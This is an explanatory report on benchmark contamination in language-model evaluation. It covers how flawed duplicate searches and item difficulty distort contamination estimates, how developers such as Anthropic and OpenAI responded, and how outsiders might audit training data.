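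Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 items, and that the training data contain duplicates of 200. The model solves 90% of those 200 and 60% of the other 800. Without contamination, it would have solved 60% of both groups. Its full score is (180 + 480)/1,000 = 66%, so contamination has added six points. What the developer reports depends on how many of the 200 items the search flags:

| Share of the 200 items flagged | Items in the "clean" subset | Score on that subset | Estimated gain |
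|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 60.0% | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 900 | 63.3% | 2.7 points |
| 6.5% | 987 | 65.7% | 0.3 points |

In the last row, the search misses 187 contaminated items, which stay in the "clean" subset and raise its score. The developer would conclude that contamination hardly mattered. A worse search makes contamination look less important, and readers can't tell this from the two scores. They need to know the search's recall to interpret a small gap, but developers rarely measure it.

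Differences in difficulty can also mislead, even if the search is perfect. If exposure had no effect, but the 200 items were easier and the model solved 75% of them, the full score would be 63% and the clean score 60%. The three-point gap would look like a gain from exposure but would come only from the easier items. This is a realistic worry for programming tests, because easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

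Comparing full and clean scores can miss a real effect if the contaminated items are harder than the rest. If the model would have solved only 40% of the 200 contaminated items without exposure, and exposure raised this to 60%, the full and clean scores would both be 60%. The estimated gain would be zero, although the model would have scored 56% on the whole benchmark without contamination.

A developer can partly correct for difficulty by testing a second model that has not trained on the benchmark. If that model also does 15 points better on the flagged items than on the rest, the flagged items are probably just easier. A model trained before the benchmark was published is a natural choice, but it may solve too few items of either kind for the gap between its scores to be informative.

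### When the filter has already failed

Once a model has trained on a benchmark, its developer can publish the score with a warning, try to correct the score, or use another test. Anthropic published its AIME score with a warning. It tried to correct for contamination in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

According to an online summary of that card, Anthropic treated some leakage as inevitable and chose a method for each benchmark, based partly on whether it could create new, equally difficult versions of the questions. For SWE-bench, a Claude model compared each of the new model's program fixes with the official fix and gave it a memorization score between 0 and 1. An evaluator can use such scores to exclude the most suspicious tasks and see whether the result changes.

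This check doesn't need the training data, so in principle any evaluator with the model's answers and the official fixes could repeat it. But it can produce both false positives and false negatives. Some bugs have only one sensible fix, so a model that solves one without having seen the official fix will still match it. A model that has memorized the idea behind a fix could also receive a low score if it implements that idea in different code.

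OpenAI went further and stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

They found serious flaws in about 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In some, the hidden tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used a different name failed. In others, the tests covered more than the task. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

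A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%, close to the best result at the time. Much of the remaining progress would therefore have had to come from tasks that a model could hardly solve without inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the six months of progress.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task: its own GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the official fix and could try different approaches across 15 turns, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the exact change to the code when given little more than a task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original program word for word.

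An interrogator that has the answer might reveal it, so OpenAI had another model check for this in the strongest cases, and people also reviewed those cases. The transcripts are convincing evidence that each model had seen some of the tasks. They don't show how much of the benchmark each model had seen, because OpenAI published examples but no count.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete official fix. But in a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken. If those tasks were all impossible, no model without inside knowledge could score above about 70%, yet Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%. Some of the broken tasks may have tests that are too lenient or that a good guess will pass. Contamination is another possible explanation, and the score alone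 isn't enough to tell which is right.

A developer can also write newer items for an existing type of test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI built its own version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

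The two new flaws are especially good evidence of ability because no training text could have described them as part of the test. The rest of the result is harder for outsiders to assess because OpenAI wrote and ran this version itself. It also has only 20 items, so each one is worth five percentage points.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider who wants to confirm any of this without the training data has to question the model, as OpenAI did with its competitors' models. This reveals much less than a search of the data. In the AIME case, an outsider could have noticed that 27,903 and 32,768 don't add up to 237, but couldn't have looked up the reworded questions in Anthropic's training data that probably explained the mismatch.

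Outsiders also can't catch simple mistakes in what a company reports. In the first version of the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stated that the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. In a correction, Anthropic disclosed that it had mixed the public training and test sets and trained on both. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with one of scores on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which the model had not trained on. Those scores came from the foundation that runs the benchmark.

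Anthropic deserves credit for the correction. But without it, readers could not have found the error, because they could not inspect the data.

#### Private tests

The semi-private puzzles kept the ARC-AGI-1 score meaningful even after the public ones had been used in training. Private tests have become a common response to contamination for this reason. However, they prevent both the developer and the benchmark's owner from searching the training data for test questions, since the developer doesn't have the questions and the owner doesn't have the data.

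Cursor, which makes a programming tool, draws the tasks in its CursorBench test from real use of its product and measures the scores itself. An AI developer that quotes a CursorBench result can't search its training data for tasks that Cursor hasn't shared. If that data includes similar work from the same projects, both companies may miss it.

String matching offers a partial solution. The owner of a private test could convert each run of 13 words to a hash, a number from which nobody can easily recover the words, and give the developer only the hashes. The developer would hash its training data the same way and look for matching numbers. But changing one word produces a different hash, so this could find copies but not rewordings. An LLM judge has to read both texts, so one side must show its material to the other or to someone both trust.

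#### The penalty for openness

Developers who publish their training data make themselves easier to criticize. Spiesberger's search produced some unflattering figures about Olmo 3, which the researchers chose because its data were available. No outsider can produce comparable figures for Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 without the developer's help.

Spiesberger and colleagues write that it would be unfair to infer that Olmo's contamination is unusual, and that doing so would create "a perverse incentive against transparency." If contamination is known in an open model but not in a closed one, the difference mostly reflects how closely people have examined each model.

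#### Audits and shared indexes

An outside auditor could search the training data under a confidentiality agreement. AI companies already let outsiders test unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, has external evaluators test different versions of its models, including versions without safety training, but it does not mention training data in its account of their role.

The company could let an auditor check its training data without handing over a copy. It could index the data and let the auditor submit benchmark items, and the index could return the number of matches or a few short passages. Tools such as infini-gram mini already do this for trillions of tokens of public text. To find rewordings, the company would also have to run an embedding search, which takes far more computation, and have a judge read the closest matches.

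The hard part would be confirming that the index is complete. Developers train on many datasets at different stages, and leaving even one small dataset out of the index, like the set of prompts with the ZebraLogic copies, can matter. An auditor could test for gaps by getting the model to recite unusual passages at length and searching the index for them. If a passage isn't there, some data are probably missing. This test would work only for text that the model has memorized, so it could miss the absence of a dataset of reworded questions.

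Public indexes of web text are a weaker substitute that outsiders can use today. If a benchmark question appears in a public crawl, any company that trains on web pages could have collected it, but the index can't show whether a particular company kept or removed it. These indexes also don't cover licensed data, users' conversations or synthetic text. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 includes data from users who agreed to share it and data Anthropic generated itself.

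Companies could make their claims easier to check without releasing their data. They could publish a list of the benchmark items that their search flagged, with the score on each. Other researchers could then test uncontaminated models on the flagged and unflagged items to see whether the flagged ones are easier. These researchers could also plant reworded items in public text and run the company's published method on it to measure recall. Spiesberger and colleagues ask developers to take a smaller step and report how many duplicates their filters find.
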